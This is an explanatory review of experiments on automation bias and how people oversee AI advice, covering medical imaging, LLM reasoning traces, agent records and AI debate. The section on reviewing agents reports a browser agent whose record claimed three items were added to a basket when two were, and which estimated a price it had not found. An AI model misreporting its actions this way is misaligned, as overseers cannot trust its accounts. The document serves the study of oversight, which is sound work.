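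The researchers ran the experiment in three ways. Some radiologists saw different patients in each condition. Others saw the same patients in all four conditions, with at least two weeks between readings of the same patient. A third group read each X-ray without the AI and later with it. Results were similar across the three, so memory of an earlier reading is unlikely to explain them. Many chest conditions have no definitive test, so the researchers measured accuracy by how close an answer was to the average opinion of five chest specialists.

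The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. When they could see its predictions, the gap between their probabilities and the AI's shrank by 18%, so they did not ignore it. But on average they became no more accurate, because gains in some cases cancelled out losses in others. They did better with the AI when it was confident that a condition was absent, and worse when its probability was in the middle of the range. Seeing the clinical history, which the AI had not used, reduced their error by 4%.

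To explain this, Agarwal and colleagues fitted a model of how radiologists combine two opinions:

log(final odds) = b × log(AI evidence) + d × log(own odds)

The AI evidence is the factor by which the AI's prediction should multiply the odds that the patient has the condition. A radiologist who counts only what the AI adds to their own reading, and weights both correctly, gives the AI evidence a weight (b) of 1 and their own reading a weight (d) of 1. In the best-fitting model, b was 0.26 and d was 0.88, so radiologists gave the AI far less weight than their own reading, which Agarwal and colleagues call automation neglect. They also treated the AI's evidence as independent of their own, although both came from the same X-ray. This is the correlation neglect that Amin and colleagues described in theory.

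The two mistakes can shift a radiologist's estimate in opposite directions. Suppose 10% of patients have a condition, a radiologist puts this patient's chance at 20%, and the AI predicts 30%. Compared with the 10% base rate, the AI's prediction multiplies the odds by about 3.9. If the AI used separate evidence from the radiologist's, the right answer would be 49%, and the estimated weights would leave the radiologist much too low, at about 30%. But if the AI only picked up the same shadow the radiologist had already considered, the right answer is still 20%, and 30% is too high. So a radiologist who gives the AI little weight can still be misled by it.

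This also helps reconcile the experiment with the mammography results. Dratsch and colleagues measured what happened when a suggestion was wrong, while the weight of 0.26 measures how radiologists responded to predictions in general, most of which were useful. A radiologist can give an AI too little weight overall and still follow it when it is wrong about a particular scan. The form of the advice may matter as well, since the radiologists in the mammography study saw a definite grade and those in the experiment saw probabilities.

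Agarwal and colleagues conclude that most cases should go to either the AI or a radiologist alone. Even where seeing the AI's prediction improved radiologists' accuracy, the AI alone was more accurate still, and having its predictions saved them no time. For one condition, airspace opacity, the best policy involved a radiologist in 51% of cases if a missed diagnosis was considered serious enough, and in most of those the radiologist did not see the AI's prediction. If radiologists correctly combined the prediction with their own information, many more cases would go to a radiologist with AI. The radiologists had some experience with the program, having studied 50 example cases with its output beforehand, but the experiment cannot show how years of feedback might change their performance. The program was also an early one, from 2019, and gave radiologists only a number, with nothing they could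 check.

Not all experts give AI so little weight. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images of tissue, first alone and then, after two weeks, with an AI's estimate. For quantities like this, researchers often use the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

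If an expert first says 40%, the AI says 60% and the expert settles on 50%, the weight given to the AI's advice is 0.5. Earlier research on advice in general found an average of about 0.3. Rosbach and colleagues used a related statistical model and found that the AI's estimate had almost as much influence as the expert's own first estimate, and more under time pressure.

The AI improved the experts' estimates overall, but in about 7% of judgments, the experts abandoned a correct assessment after receiving wrong advice. Time pressure did not make this more common, though it made the resulting errors larger. The 7% figure is much lower than the error rates in the mammography experiment, partly because it excludes cases the expert had already got wrong. It may still overstate the AI's influence, since experts who repeat an estimate after two weeks would sometimes change a correct answer without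 any advice.

### Errors that are hard to spot

Human-factors researchers have mostly linked automation bias to doing several things at once, as pilots do. But Rosbach and colleagues note that people with only one task show it too. One suspected cause is the difficulty of verifying the automated answer, a link Lyell and Coiera made in a 2017 review.

*Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment that fits that idea. In it, 2,784 online workers saw tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports, each with a figure that an AI had supposedly extracted, and judged whether the figure was correct. The researchers made up the errors, basing them on mistakes that language models make. Workers caught 82% of misspelled numbers and about 77% of numbers copied from the wrong year or category, where they had to find the right cell in the table. They caught only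 31% of errors that required applying the definitions of a valid figure, although the definitions were at the bottom of every screen.

Difficulty also led workers to reject right answers. One table had a correct figure, but only 21% of workers accepted it, because recognising it required knowing the difference between two ways of counting emissions from purchased electricity. Workers did not slow down for wrong figures, spending an average of 54 seconds on them and 55 on right ones.

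Beck and colleagues also required half of the workers to enter the correct figure whenever they marked one as wrong, which made rejecting figures more work. These workers accepted more wrong figures, which the researchers present as a warning about cognitive shortcuts. But they also rejected fewer correct figures, and their overall accuracy was slightly higher, at 68% against 66%. This difference disappeared in a model that accounted for workers' characteristics. Offering a bonus to the most accurate tenth of workers made no clear difference.

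In the mammography experiment, Dratsch and colleagues began with ten correct suggestions to build trust. Beck and colleagues tested whether such a start matters by making the first three figures either all correct or all wrong. This had no noticeable effect on people's responses to the next seven. Three examples may be too few to change anyone's mind, or people may already have firm opinions about AI.

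### How far planted errors resemble real ones

The range from 82% to 31% shows that a detection rate depends heavily on which errors the researchers plant. Beck and colleagues' workers would have looked like good overseers if the study had used only misspelled numbers, and like poor ones if it had used only violations of the definitions. Real AI errors may also cluster on difficult cases, where people are likely to go wrong as well. A false answer planted on an easy case is easier to catch than many real errors would be.

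Experiments with simulated advice can establish cause and effect. When researchers randomly assign correct or incorrect advice and people who get the incorrect advice do worse, the advice caused the difference. The advice doesn't have to come from an AI, as long as people believe it does. But the cases in these experiments had no consequences for patients, and clinicians might take more care, or have less time, at work.

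The number of errors also depends on how often the advice is wrong. Inexperienced readers in the mammography experiment misgraded about 80% of the mammograms that had wrong suggestions. With 30% of suggestions wrong, that comes to about 24 such errors per 100 mammograms. If they behaved the same way with a program that was wrong 2% of the time, there would be fewer than two.

A high error rate can also change who looks like a good judge. Among 1,230 workers who had answered a survey about their attitudes to AI, Beck and colleagues found that sceptics were more accurate than those who liked it. But four of the seven AI figures the researchers scored were wrong, so a worker who rejected everything would have been right 57% of the time, and one who accepted everything only 43%. Suppose a sceptic catches 70% of wrong answers and rejects 20% of right ones, while an enthusiast catches 60% and rejects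 15%. In this experiment the sceptic would score 74% and the enthusiast 71%. With an AI that was wrong only 5% of the time, the sceptic would score about 80% and the enthusiast 84%. An employer would need to know how often its own AI is wrong before using this result to choose sceptical reviewers.

Sivaraman, Morrison and colleagues (2025) object more broadly in *Over-Relying on Reliance* that measures of trust, reliance and performance on the AI's own task often don't show when AI is useful to clinicians. For example, a physician may reject a prediction but still order a useful test because of it, and an experiment that scores only the diagnosis would not measure that benefit.

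People may also behave differently when errors are rare. If they check less, as the models of checking effort predict, they will catch a smaller share of the errors than in the experiment. To measure this, researchers would have to plant errors at a realistic rate, which takes many cases. At an error rate of 1%, a radiologist would have to read 1,200 mammograms to see 12 wrong suggestions, the number that Dratsch and colleagues included in 40 mammograms.

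## Experiments on ways to make people check

Designers have tried many ways to make people more careful with AI advice, such as delaying it, hiding it until the person has answered, or attaching a warning. Researchers often judge these methods by whether people accept fewer wrong answers, but this can mislead, because someone who becomes suspicious of all the AI's advice will also accept fewer wrong answers.

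### Adding doubt and adding discrimination

Suppose an AI is right in 80 of 100 cases, and a loan officer accepts 70% of its right answers and 50% of its wrong ones. A general warning makes the officer more suspicious, so both acceptance rates fall by 20 percentage points. A different remedy helps the officer recognise some of the wrong answers and does not change how often the officer accepts right ones.

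| | Right answers rejected (of 80) | Wrong answers accepted (of 20) | Total mistakes | Total mistakes if 50 of the 100 answers are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 24 | 10 | 34 | 40 |
| Remedy that adds doubt | 40 | 6 | 46 | 40 |
| Remedy that adds discrimination | 24 | 6 | 30 | 30 |

Both remedies reduce overreliance from 10 cases to 6, so an experiment that measured only overreliance would show no difference between them. But the warning also makes the officer reject 16 more right answers. It is worthwhile only if accepting a wrong answer is more than four times as harmful as rejecting a right one. Suspicion looks better when errors are frequent, as with the sceptics in Beck and colleagues' experiment. In the last column, where half of the advice is wrong, the warning prevents as many mistakes as it causes.

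Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people pick out a signal from noise, has a separate measure for each effect:

sensitivity: d′ = Z(H) − Z(F)

criterion: c = −½ × [Z(H) + Z(F)]

Here H is the share of right answers the officer accepts, F is the share of wrong answers the officer accepts, and Z converts a share into standard deviations on a normal curve. Sensitivity measures how well the officer tells right from wrong, and the criterion measures how much evidence the officer wants before accepting an answer. The warning leaves sensitivity at 0.52 and raises the criterion from −0.26 to 0.26. The other remedy doubles sensitivity to 1.05. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) similarly separates the payoff people lose by following the AI too often or too rarely from the payoff they lose by failing to tell cases apart.

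The way a program presents its help can change people's criterion, meaning how much evidence they need to say yes, without anyone noticing. In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, Benk and Miller (2026) asked 290 people whether a set of 16 words contained a group with a given theme. People who saw an AI's recommendation needed less evidence to say yes than people without AI. Those who got tools for exploring the evidence but no recommendation had a criterion close to that of people without AI. They also took 48.5 seconds per puzzle, compared with 28.9 for people who saw only a recommendation. Neither sensitivity nor overall accuracy differed significantly between the groups. People who knew more about such puzzles were better at solving them, but their knowledge didn't affect their criterion.

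### Making people think first

A cognitive forcing function interrupts a quick, habitual decision so that the person has to think about it. Doctors were already using checklists and diagnostic time-outs for this purpose when Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) applied the idea to AI advice in *To Trust or to Think*. They argued that people rarely study each recommendation and instead act on a general impression of how competent the AI is.

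In one experiment, 199 online workers looked at photos of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and chose a replacement for it. A simulated AI was right about the ingredient 75% of the time. Some workers saw its suggestion and an explanation immediately. Others had to answer first, wait 30 seconds, or click a button before they saw the suggestion. These three forcing designs did not differ significantly from one another.

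When the AI was wrong, workers who immediately saw its suggestion followed it 64% of the time, compared with 48% for those with a forcing design. Forcing raised the share who picked the right ingredient from 8% to 27%, but workers without any AI picked it 49% of the time on the same questions, so forcing undid only part of the harm from the AI's wrong suggestions.

Overall accuracy was almost the same, at 57% with forcing and 56% without. Since the AI was wrong on a quarter of the questions, these figures imply that accuracy on the rest fell from roughly 72% to 67% with forcing. Forcing therefore seems to have made workers doubt some correct suggestions too.

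It may also have helped them check the AI's suggestion against information already on the screen. The AI's errors all came from failing to recognise the ingredient with the most carbohydrates, and its explanation listed the ingredients it had recognised. Someone who compared the list with the photo could see that an ingredient, such as the pasta, was missing. Few people made this comparison when the suggestion appeared immediately.

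The benefits were also uneven. When the AI was wrong, workers who enjoy demanding mental work chose both the right ingredient and the best replacement 11% of the time with forcing, compared with 2% without it. For the others, the rate rose from 3% to 6%, which could easily be due to chance. Workers also found the forcing designs more complex.

### Heart sounds and a failing AI

A later trial tested whether forcing helps physicians notice that an AI system has stopped working properly. In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, 2026), 48 participants classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal. The paper calls them all physicians, though 18 were final-year medical students. Participants learned at the start that the AI had been 96% accurate in earlier testing.

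The recordings came in four blocks of ten. The researchers set the AI's recommendations in advance so that 90% were right in the first block, 60% in the second, 50% in the third and none in the fourth. In the fourth block, the picture of the sound wave also came from a different recording than the one being played, as an extra sign that something had gone wrong. Half of the participants saw the AI's recommendation before they heard the recording. The other half, the forcing group, first gave their own answer and could change it after seeing the recommendation.

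Participants' average accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. They were less accurate than the AI in the first block, when it was 90% accurate, but more accurate than the AI in the other three. In those three blocks, they were still less accurate than the forcing group's first answers, which stayed about equally accurate throughout. The participants would have done better in the later blocks without seeing the AI's recommendations.

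Schlicker and colleagues expected the forcing group to do better as the AI failed. In the last block, the forcing group was right 52% of the time, compared with 65% for the group that saw the AI's answer first. Because every recommendation in that block was wrong, the forcing group gave the AI's wrong answer on 48% of the recordings. The trial gives no reason to think that forcing helped, and only weak evidence that it did harm. Each group had only 24 people, and the published averages and standard deviations give a rough 95% confidence interval for the difference from −2 to 27 percentage points.

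Only six of the 48 participants, three in each group, mentioned afterwards that the AI had become less reliable. When asked directly whether the system had changed, 18 said they had noticed a decline. Yet the forcing group had a good clue in how often they disagreed with the AI. A physician who is right about 80% of heart sounds, whether or not the AI is right about them, would disagree with it on about three of the ten recordings in the first block and eight of the ten in the last.

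But a disagreement does not show who is wrong, and participants seem to have blamed themselves. In the forcing group, confidence in first answers had fallen by the third block, although the answers were no less accurate. Trust in the AI did not fall clearly until the fourth. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the 96% figure led participants to question their own judgement before they questioned the AI.

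The decline was much faster than most real malfunctions would be. It also always came in the same order, so tiredness could have played a part, though the stable first answers are evidence against that. Participants had no patient to examine and apparently no feedback on their answers. In a hospital, a physician might eventually learn that some hearts the AI had called normal were diseased, but would be busier and might see the errors spread over months.

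### Disclaimers, highlighting and missing conclusions

*To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024) compared three remedies that change the advice itself. In the experiment, 400 online workers answered two difficult logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, and estimated the number of chickpeas or jellybeans in two jars. They answered each question alone, saw advice from the language model GPT-4o, and answered again. The advice on the logic questions was right half the time.

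One group saw plain advice. In the other groups, the researchers did one of the following:

- They added a disclaimer to every piece of advice, reminding people to verify it.
- They highlighted words to which the model had given a low probability.
- They left out the conclusion and gave only the reasoning, so that people had to work out the answer it implied.

The table shows the results for logic questions on which the worker's first answer differed from the advice.

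| | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice accepted | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain advice | 66% | 56% | 10 points |
| Disclaimer | 71% | 44% | 27 points |
| Highlighting | 52% | 38% | 14 points |
| Conclusion left out | 58% | 37% | 21 points |

All three remedies reduced overreliance, but highlighting and leaving out the conclusion also seem to have made people reject more correct advice. With highlighting, people rejected 18 more of every 100 wrong answers and 14 more of every 100 correct ones. If those figures held elsewhere, highlighting would cause more mistakes than it prevented whenever the AI was right in more than about 56% of disagreements. The increases in rejecting correct advice were not statistically significant, so this threshold is only a rough guide.

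Highlighting words according to their probability doesn't reliably show people where the AI is likely to be wrong. A model can give a word a low probability because several other words would do equally well, and it can give a high probability to every word of a false sentence. Bo and colleagues point out that users would have to understand this to interpret the colours correctly.

The disclaimer was the only remedy that significantly improved the ratio of right to wrong advice accepted, from 1.17 to 1.62. It is unclear why it worked, because the same sentence appeared under right and wrong advice, so it could not show people which advice was right. Perhaps it prompted them to reread the question, which contained everything they needed to find the answer. The improvement may also have been due to chance, since Bo and colleagues tested this ratio 12 times, counting three definitions of reliance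 for the jars, and only this result passed the usual threshold for significance. They also warn that people may learn to ignore a disclaimer they see every day.

None of the remedies improved the ratio for the jars. When people had to do the last step of the calculation themselves, many ignored the advice. If any move towards the AI's estimate counts as reliance, they used good advice 67% of the time, compared with 91% for people who saw the estimate. They also spent nearly twice as long on the advice, relative to the time they had spent on their first estimate.

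People were poor judges of their own decisions as well. On the logic questions, their confidence rose more after they wrongly followed or wrongly ignored the advice than after they chose correctly. People who feel surer after a mistake are unlikely to go back and check it.

### A traffic light from other AI models

A warning that changes from one answer to the next can give information about the case at hand. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested one in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. They gave six written cases to 72 physicians trained in AI and let them consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. The researchers had put serious errors in three of the recommendations. In an earlier trial by the same group, such errors had lowered the scores of AI-trained physicians by about 14 percentage points.

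The nudge showed physicians how accurate ChatGPT had been on standard medical tests, and gave them an accuracy rating and a traffic light for each recommendation. Under the plan Lahore University of Management Sciences registered for the trial, three AI models would rate their confidence in the recommendation. The light would be red if their average confidence was below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, orange if it was above that but below 100%, and green only at 100%.

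Physicians with the nudge scored 7.6 percentage points higher than those without it (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The score covers the quality of the diagnosis, the evidence for and against it, and the next steps. It is averaged over all six cases. If the whole improvement came from the three cases with errors, scores on those cases rose by about 15 points.

The average does not show whether physicians rejected more wrong recommendations, made better use of right ones, or both. But half of the recommendations were right, and general suspicion would have lowered performance on those cases, so an overall gain is more encouraging than a fall in overreliance alone. The effect may also have been larger than the average among physicians who saw the nudge, which under the registered plan appeared only when a physician opened the recommendation. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians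 Wrong* reports that only about 70% of physicians in the earlier trial consulted ChatGPT.

The trial cannot separate the effects of the nudge's two parts, the benchmark figure and the traffic light. The figure might have helped on its own, since the *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists giving people accurate expectations of a system as a possible remedy for automation bias. A third group that saw only the figure would have shown how much the light added.

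It is also unclear how well the light would work on errors that ChatGPT makes itself. The researchers planted the errors, and other models may find a planted error easier to spot than one they would have made themselves. Kim and colleagues found that models often choose the same wrong answer, and the plan lists GPT-5.1 itself as one of the three raters. If all three were certain of the same wrong answer, the light would be green, and physicians would have more reason to accept that answer than without the light.

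### Which remedies the evidence favours

Delays, disclaimers and having people answer first add doubt or effort, but no information about which answers are wrong. They can still improve discrimination when people have something to check but have not looked at it. That may be why forcing helped with the meal photos, where a missing ingredient revealed the AI's error, and why a disclaimer may have helped with logic questions. With the heart sounds, participants could compare the AI's judgement only with their own uncertain one, and having to state theirs first did not help. The three experiments differ in many other ways, so testing this explanation requires an experiment that varies only how easy the answer is to check.

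The evidence is better for remedies that give people information about the particular answer or the kind of case. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviewed experiments on how people deal with false statements from chatbots and similar systems. General warnings had the weakest and most mixed results. In one study, the standard warning that ChatGPT can make mistakes did not change how medical students used its diagnoses. People relied less on wrong answers when the answers cited sources or visibly contradicted themselves. In another study, which covered three kinds of task, descriptions of where the AI tends to fail helped people find its errors and rely on it more appropriately.

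The traffic light is one of these remedies, as long as the models behind it can detect the errors. A source is more useful in one respect, because a person can open and read it, whereas for a physician a red light is only a signal to look harder. Blanchard and colleagues caution that evidence for targeted information is still limited.

They also found that nearly all the studies measured whether people relied on the AI, but few measured whether people had become sceptical or had checked anything. A worker who rejects a wrong answer may have found the mistake or may simply distrust AI.

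An organisation can also stop asking people to judge the AI's advice. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) proposes that a person and an AI each decide independently. If they agree, their answer stands. Otherwise, a second person who has not seen the AI's answer decides. The researchers simulated this procedure using more than 41,000 human judgements from ten existing datasets, including diagnoses of skin cancer and judgements of whether videos were fake. On average, the procedure was about 4.5 percentage points more accurate than giving people the AI's advice.

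The improvement came mostly from siding with the AI more often. When people disagreed with the AI's advice, they switched to its answer in 34% of cases where it was right and 20% where it was wrong, a difference of 14 points. The second person sided with the AI in 71% of the cases where it was right and 53% where it was wrong, a difference of 18 points. So the second person was only slightly better at telling right advice from wrong, but sided with the AI much more often, which helped because the AI was right 77% of the time overall.

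When the AI was wrong, the procedure was about 12 points less accurate than giving people its advice. It also needed a second person in 22% to 49% of cases, depending on the dataset. A hospital that wants the most accurate decisions overall might accept these drawbacks, but the procedure would be a poor choice if the physicians' main job is to catch the AI's errors.

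## Experiments on explanations, reasoning traces and AI debate

The information people most often get about a particular answer is the AI's own reasons for it. A program may highlight the words that led it to call a film review positive, and a language model may show pages of working. These reasons could help people tell right answers from wrong ones, or they could make every answer more convincing. Researchers test this by comparing how often people accept right and wrong answers with and without the reasons.

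### Explanations that increase agreement

Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) pointed out in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* that in many early experiments that seemed to show that explanations improve decisions, the AI was more accurate than the people. Anything that made people agree with the AI more often therefore raised their scores, and letting the AI decide alone would have raised them further.

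Bansal and colleagues therefore chose cases on which the AI was about as accurate as unaided people. Online workers classified 50 beer reviews or 50 book reviews as positive or negative, or answered 20 LSAT logic questions. The AI was right on 84% of the reviews and 65% of the logic questions. Some workers saw only the AI's recommendation and a confidence score. Others also saw an explanation, either highlighted text for the reviews or a short written argument for the logic questions. Each condition had about 100 workers.

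Workers who saw only the AI's recommendation and confidence score were more accurate than either the AI or people alone. On beer reviews, they were right 89% of the time, compared with 84% for the AI and 82% for people alone. Workers who also saw highlighted words were right 88% of the time, and explanations did not significantly improve accuracy on any of the tasks.

On the beer reviews and logic questions, an explanation of the AI's recommended answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. The averages hide these opposite effects. The explanations, unlike a general warning, led people to accept an answer on less evidence.

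Better explanations did not solve the problem. Workers who saw phrases that a researcher had picked by hand as the most convincing were not significantly more accurate than those who saw the software's choices. For the logic questions, a researcher shortened a test-preparation book's explanations of the right options and wrote arguments for the wrong options in the same style, so readers could not tell from the tone of an argument that it was wrong.

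Book reviews were an exception. When the AI was wrong about one, people who saw an explanation were about five percentage points more accurate than those who saw only the confidence score. Most of the AI's mistakes were on reviews that people usually judged correctly by themselves. The workers also found out after each review whether they had been right, so they may have learned from a few obvious AI mistakes to rely on it less.

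### Explanations that make checking cheap

Reading an explanation of a short review takes about as much effort as reading the review. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) suspected that this was why explanations had failed to reduce overreliance. They ran the maze experiments that Fok and Weld later drew on for their theory of verification.

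Participants had to say which of four exits a maze led to, with help from a simulated AI that was right 80% of the time. The mazes measured 10, 25 or 50 squares on each side. Half of the first 340 participants saw only the exit the AI named, and the rest also saw a highlighted route to it. Whenever the AI was wrong, its route crossed a wall.

On the small and medium mazes, the route made no clear difference to how often people accepted wrong answers. On the largest mazes, people who saw the route accepted fewer wrong answers and were more accurate overall. The researchers had also expected an effect on the medium mazes. In another experiment, they gave the route as written directions ("left, up, right"), which people had to trace themselves. People who saw the directions accepted about as many wrong answers as people who saw no explanation.

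In an experiment with 114 people on the largest mazes, participants also accepted fewer wrong answers when a correct answer earned them 50 cents rather than one cent. This fits the assumption in Huang and colleagues' model that people weigh the effort of checking against the reward.

In a small follow-up, the route turned blue after it crossed a wall. The 15 people who saw this version had about 45 chances to accept a wrong answer and never did. This is good evidence that overreliance isn't inevitable, but it isn't much of a remedy, because software that can colour the illegal part of a route has already found the error and could simply withhold the answer. The plain route is a better model of human checking, since the person has to find the flaw. But even with the plain route, the researchers made sure that every wrong answer came with a flaw people could see, whereas a program that misreads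 a mammogram may give a reason with no visible flaw.

### Reasoning that people cannot verify

In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) designed an experiment in which participants could not verify the answers. They used mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from the entrance exam for the Indian Institutes of Technology, and recruited high-school graduates, who would know the subjects but probably not be able to solve the problems. Each participant judged eight answers from the language model DeepSeek R1, four right and four wrong, and earned 25 cents for each correct judgment.

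The researchers assigned 25 people to each of five conditions. Everyone saw the problem and the model's answer, and four of the groups also saw one of the following:

- the reasoning trace, which is the text a language model writes before its answer
- a summary of the trace by another model, similar to what many AI companies show their users
- an argument for the answer, which another model wrote afterwards
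- arguments for and against the answer, also written afterwards

The table gives the results. "False trust" is the share of accepted answers that were wrong.

| What people saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | All answers accepted | False trust | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 57.3% | 47.3% | 53.1% |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 64.5% | 41.9% | 60.5% |
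| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 58.5% | 43.6% | 57.5% |
| Argument for | 74.0% | 58.0% | 66.0% | 43.9% | 58.0% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 57.3% | 40.9% | 60.4% |

People who saw only the answer did little better than a coin toss, so the researchers had largely succeeded in preventing verification.

Palod and colleagues' figures only partly support their conclusion that traces and one-sided arguments persuade people without informing them, and that only arguments both for and against an answer help people tell whether it is right. The one-sided argument did make people accept more answers, both right and wrong. But people who saw the full trace accepted many more right answers than people who saw no explanation, and no more wrong ones. They were as accurate as people who saw both sides, and false trust was highest among people who saw no explanation.

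Sensitivity (d′), which measures how well people tell right answers from wrong ones, follows the same pattern. It comes to 0.16 for the answer alone, 0.39 for the summary, 0.44 for the one-sided argument, 0.54 for arguments on both sides and 0.57 for the trace. The traces therefore seem to have given people some useful information about problems they could not solve.

People who saw both sides rejected about seven more of every 100 wrong answers than people who saw the trace, but also about seven more of every 100 right ones. The two groups made mistakes equally often only because half of the answers were wrong. If the same rates held for an AI that was right 90% of the time, people who saw both sides would make about six more mistakes per 100 answers. Showing both sides would still be worthwhile where accepting a wrong answer does far more harm than rejecting a right one.

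Groups of 25 are too small to rank the five conditions. The 95% confidence intervals are about ±7 percentage points for accuracy and ±10 for wrong answers accepted. These intervals are probably too narrow, because they were calculated as if each person's eight judgments were independent. Palod and colleagues used a statistical model that allows for differences between people and between problems. They found that people who saw both sides were more accurate than those who saw only the answer (p = 0.032) and accepted fewer wrong answers than those who saw the one-sided argument (p = 0.017). But these were two of 12 comparisons of accuracy and acceptance, and neither would be statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons. The researchers would have needed about 180 people in each group to reliably detect the seven-point difference in wrong answers accepted between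 the first and last rows of the table.

The experiment gives firmer evidence about what people find helpful. In 83% of cases, people said that the one-sided argument helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer, compared with 57% for the trace. But a different model had written the argument after seeing only the problem and the answer, so people usually thought they understood R1's reasoning after reading a text that was not based on it. Researchers test separately, without human participants, whether traces show how a model reached its answer.

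People may have learned something from reasoning traces they found unhelpful. When they found a trace helpful, they accepted 87% of the answers and judged 56% correctly. When they found it unhelpful, they accepted 36% and judged 67% correctly. A muddled trace may be a sign that the model had trouble with the question, though the groups are small and the researchers did not set out to test this.

### Missing steps and confident wording

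Someone who cannot solve a problem may still notice that the reasoning contradicts itself. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) tested how often people notice such flaws. Each of 800 online workers read one piece of AI reasoning about whether the behaviour in a picture and a short text was morally acceptable, then said whether the reasoning contained a factual or logical error. The researchers had left some of the reasoning intact. In the rest, they had added a contradiction, added an invented detail or removed an important step.

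| Change to the reasoning | People who reported an error |
|---|---|
| None | 15.5% |
| Missing step | 39.4% |
| Invented detail | 66.3% |
| Contradiction | 69.0% |

Readers can find a contradiction by comparing two sentences, and an invented detail by looking at the picture. To notice a missing step, they have to work out for themselves what the reasoning should have included. A radiologist faces a similar difficulty when a program fails to mark a tumour. Missing steps were also the most common flaw the researchers found in unaltered reasoning from six AI models. AI models asked to find the errors overlooked missing steps more often than any other kind.

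Confident wording, such as "clearly" and "without doubt", lowered the odds of people reporting an error by about 39% compared with neutral wording. It didn't noticeably change how much they agreed with the AI's verdict or how much they said they trusted it. The researchers asked people directly whether there was an error, so readers who aren't asked might well notice fewer errors.

### Reviewing the actions of an AI agent

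An AI agent that uses a computer leaves a record of what it did, such as which pages it opened and which buttons it clicked. Much of this record is easier to verify than an argument, because a person can visit the same pages, but it may have dozens of steps. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of how people review such records, using Magentic-UI, a Microsoft Research agent that operates a web browser. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company.

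In the first study, participants ran three tasks at once and could change the agent's plan or take over the browser. One of nine attempts to put a pizza in an online shopping basket failed, as did five of ten attempts to list tuna recipes from a website. Ten of twelve attempts to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium gave a wrong answer. In six of these, the agent had not found the child's price and had estimated it. Three of the six participants noticed, but none of them reached the right answer.

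The record could be wrong. In the failed pizza order, it listed three items as added to the basket, but the browser showed only two. The participant read the record and believed it. Another participant saw that the agent was not using the aquarium's official website and decided to trust it anyway.

The second study showed participants one of three summaries in place of the long record, which remained available. The summaries were a flowchart of the agent's actions, a short text with links to screenshots, and a checklist of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. When the agent's answer was wrong, participants judged it correctly 39% of the time with the flowchart, 52% with the linked text and 65% with the checklist. They also spent longest on the checklist, almost nine minutes per task. However, each summary was used with different tasks, which may account for much of the difference,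 and each percentage is based on about 23 judgments.

The participants' comments help explain the flowchart's poor result. People who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process had looked reasonable. A flowchart shows that the agent visited a sensible website and read the prices, but not that it read the wrong price.

In the third study, the researchers built a new display based on the checklist. The display marked each requirement as met, unknown or contradicted, with a link to the relevant part of the record. Each participant judged four answers with this display and four with the ordinary record. Half of the answers were wrong.

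| | Ordinary record | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgments | 73% | 77% |
| Average time per answer | 233 seconds | 221 seconds |
| Average time when people caught an error | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Confidence when people accepted a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

The four-point rise in correct judgments comes to two judgments out of 48. The published averages also imply that participants caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers (54%) with each display. The gain came entirely from participants accepting two right answers that they had rejected when using the ordinary record. The new display therefore helped people find errors faster but didn't help them find more, and it left them more confident in their judgments when they missed an error.

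The tick marks may explain the added confidence. The researchers prepared the checklist by hand from the agent's own account, so if the agent wrongly reported meeting a requirement, the display showed a green tick. A real system that generated its checklist from the same account would have this problem too. Participants could use the browser, and many repeated the task themselves, which may have reduced the difference between the displays.

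People liked the list of assumptions because it showed them choices they had not known the agent was making. For example, the agent assumed that the family visiting the aquarium did not live in Washington State, where residents pay a different price. But such a list covers only what the agent did. One participant said they could check individual facts but not whether the search had been complete.

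### How a debate could make checking easier

A second AI system could look for what the first left out. In 2018 Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed debate, in which two equally capable AI systems argue for opposing answers and a less knowledgeable judge decides which is right. They wanted to use the judge's decisions to train AI systems to be truthful, but a debate might also help a person decide whether to accept a single answer. The idea depends on lies being harder to defend than to expose.

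Suppose, for example, that a program draws a route through a maze to what it says is the nearest exit. A person cannot tell from that route whether another exit is nearer. A second program, rewarded for proving the first one wrong, will look for a shorter route and draw it if it finds one. The person then has to trace only that route. If the second program finds nothing, that is some evidence that the first was right, but not proof, since the second may not have searched well enough.

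Debate can also narrow a long dispute to a single step. Suppose one system presents a calculation with 1,000 steps and the other says the result is wrong. The first system states the value it had reached halfway through. If the other system disputes that value, the error must be in the first half of the calculation, and if it accepts the value, the error must be in the second half. Each round halves the number of steps in dispute, so after ten rounds only one remains, and the judge can check it without understanding the rest.

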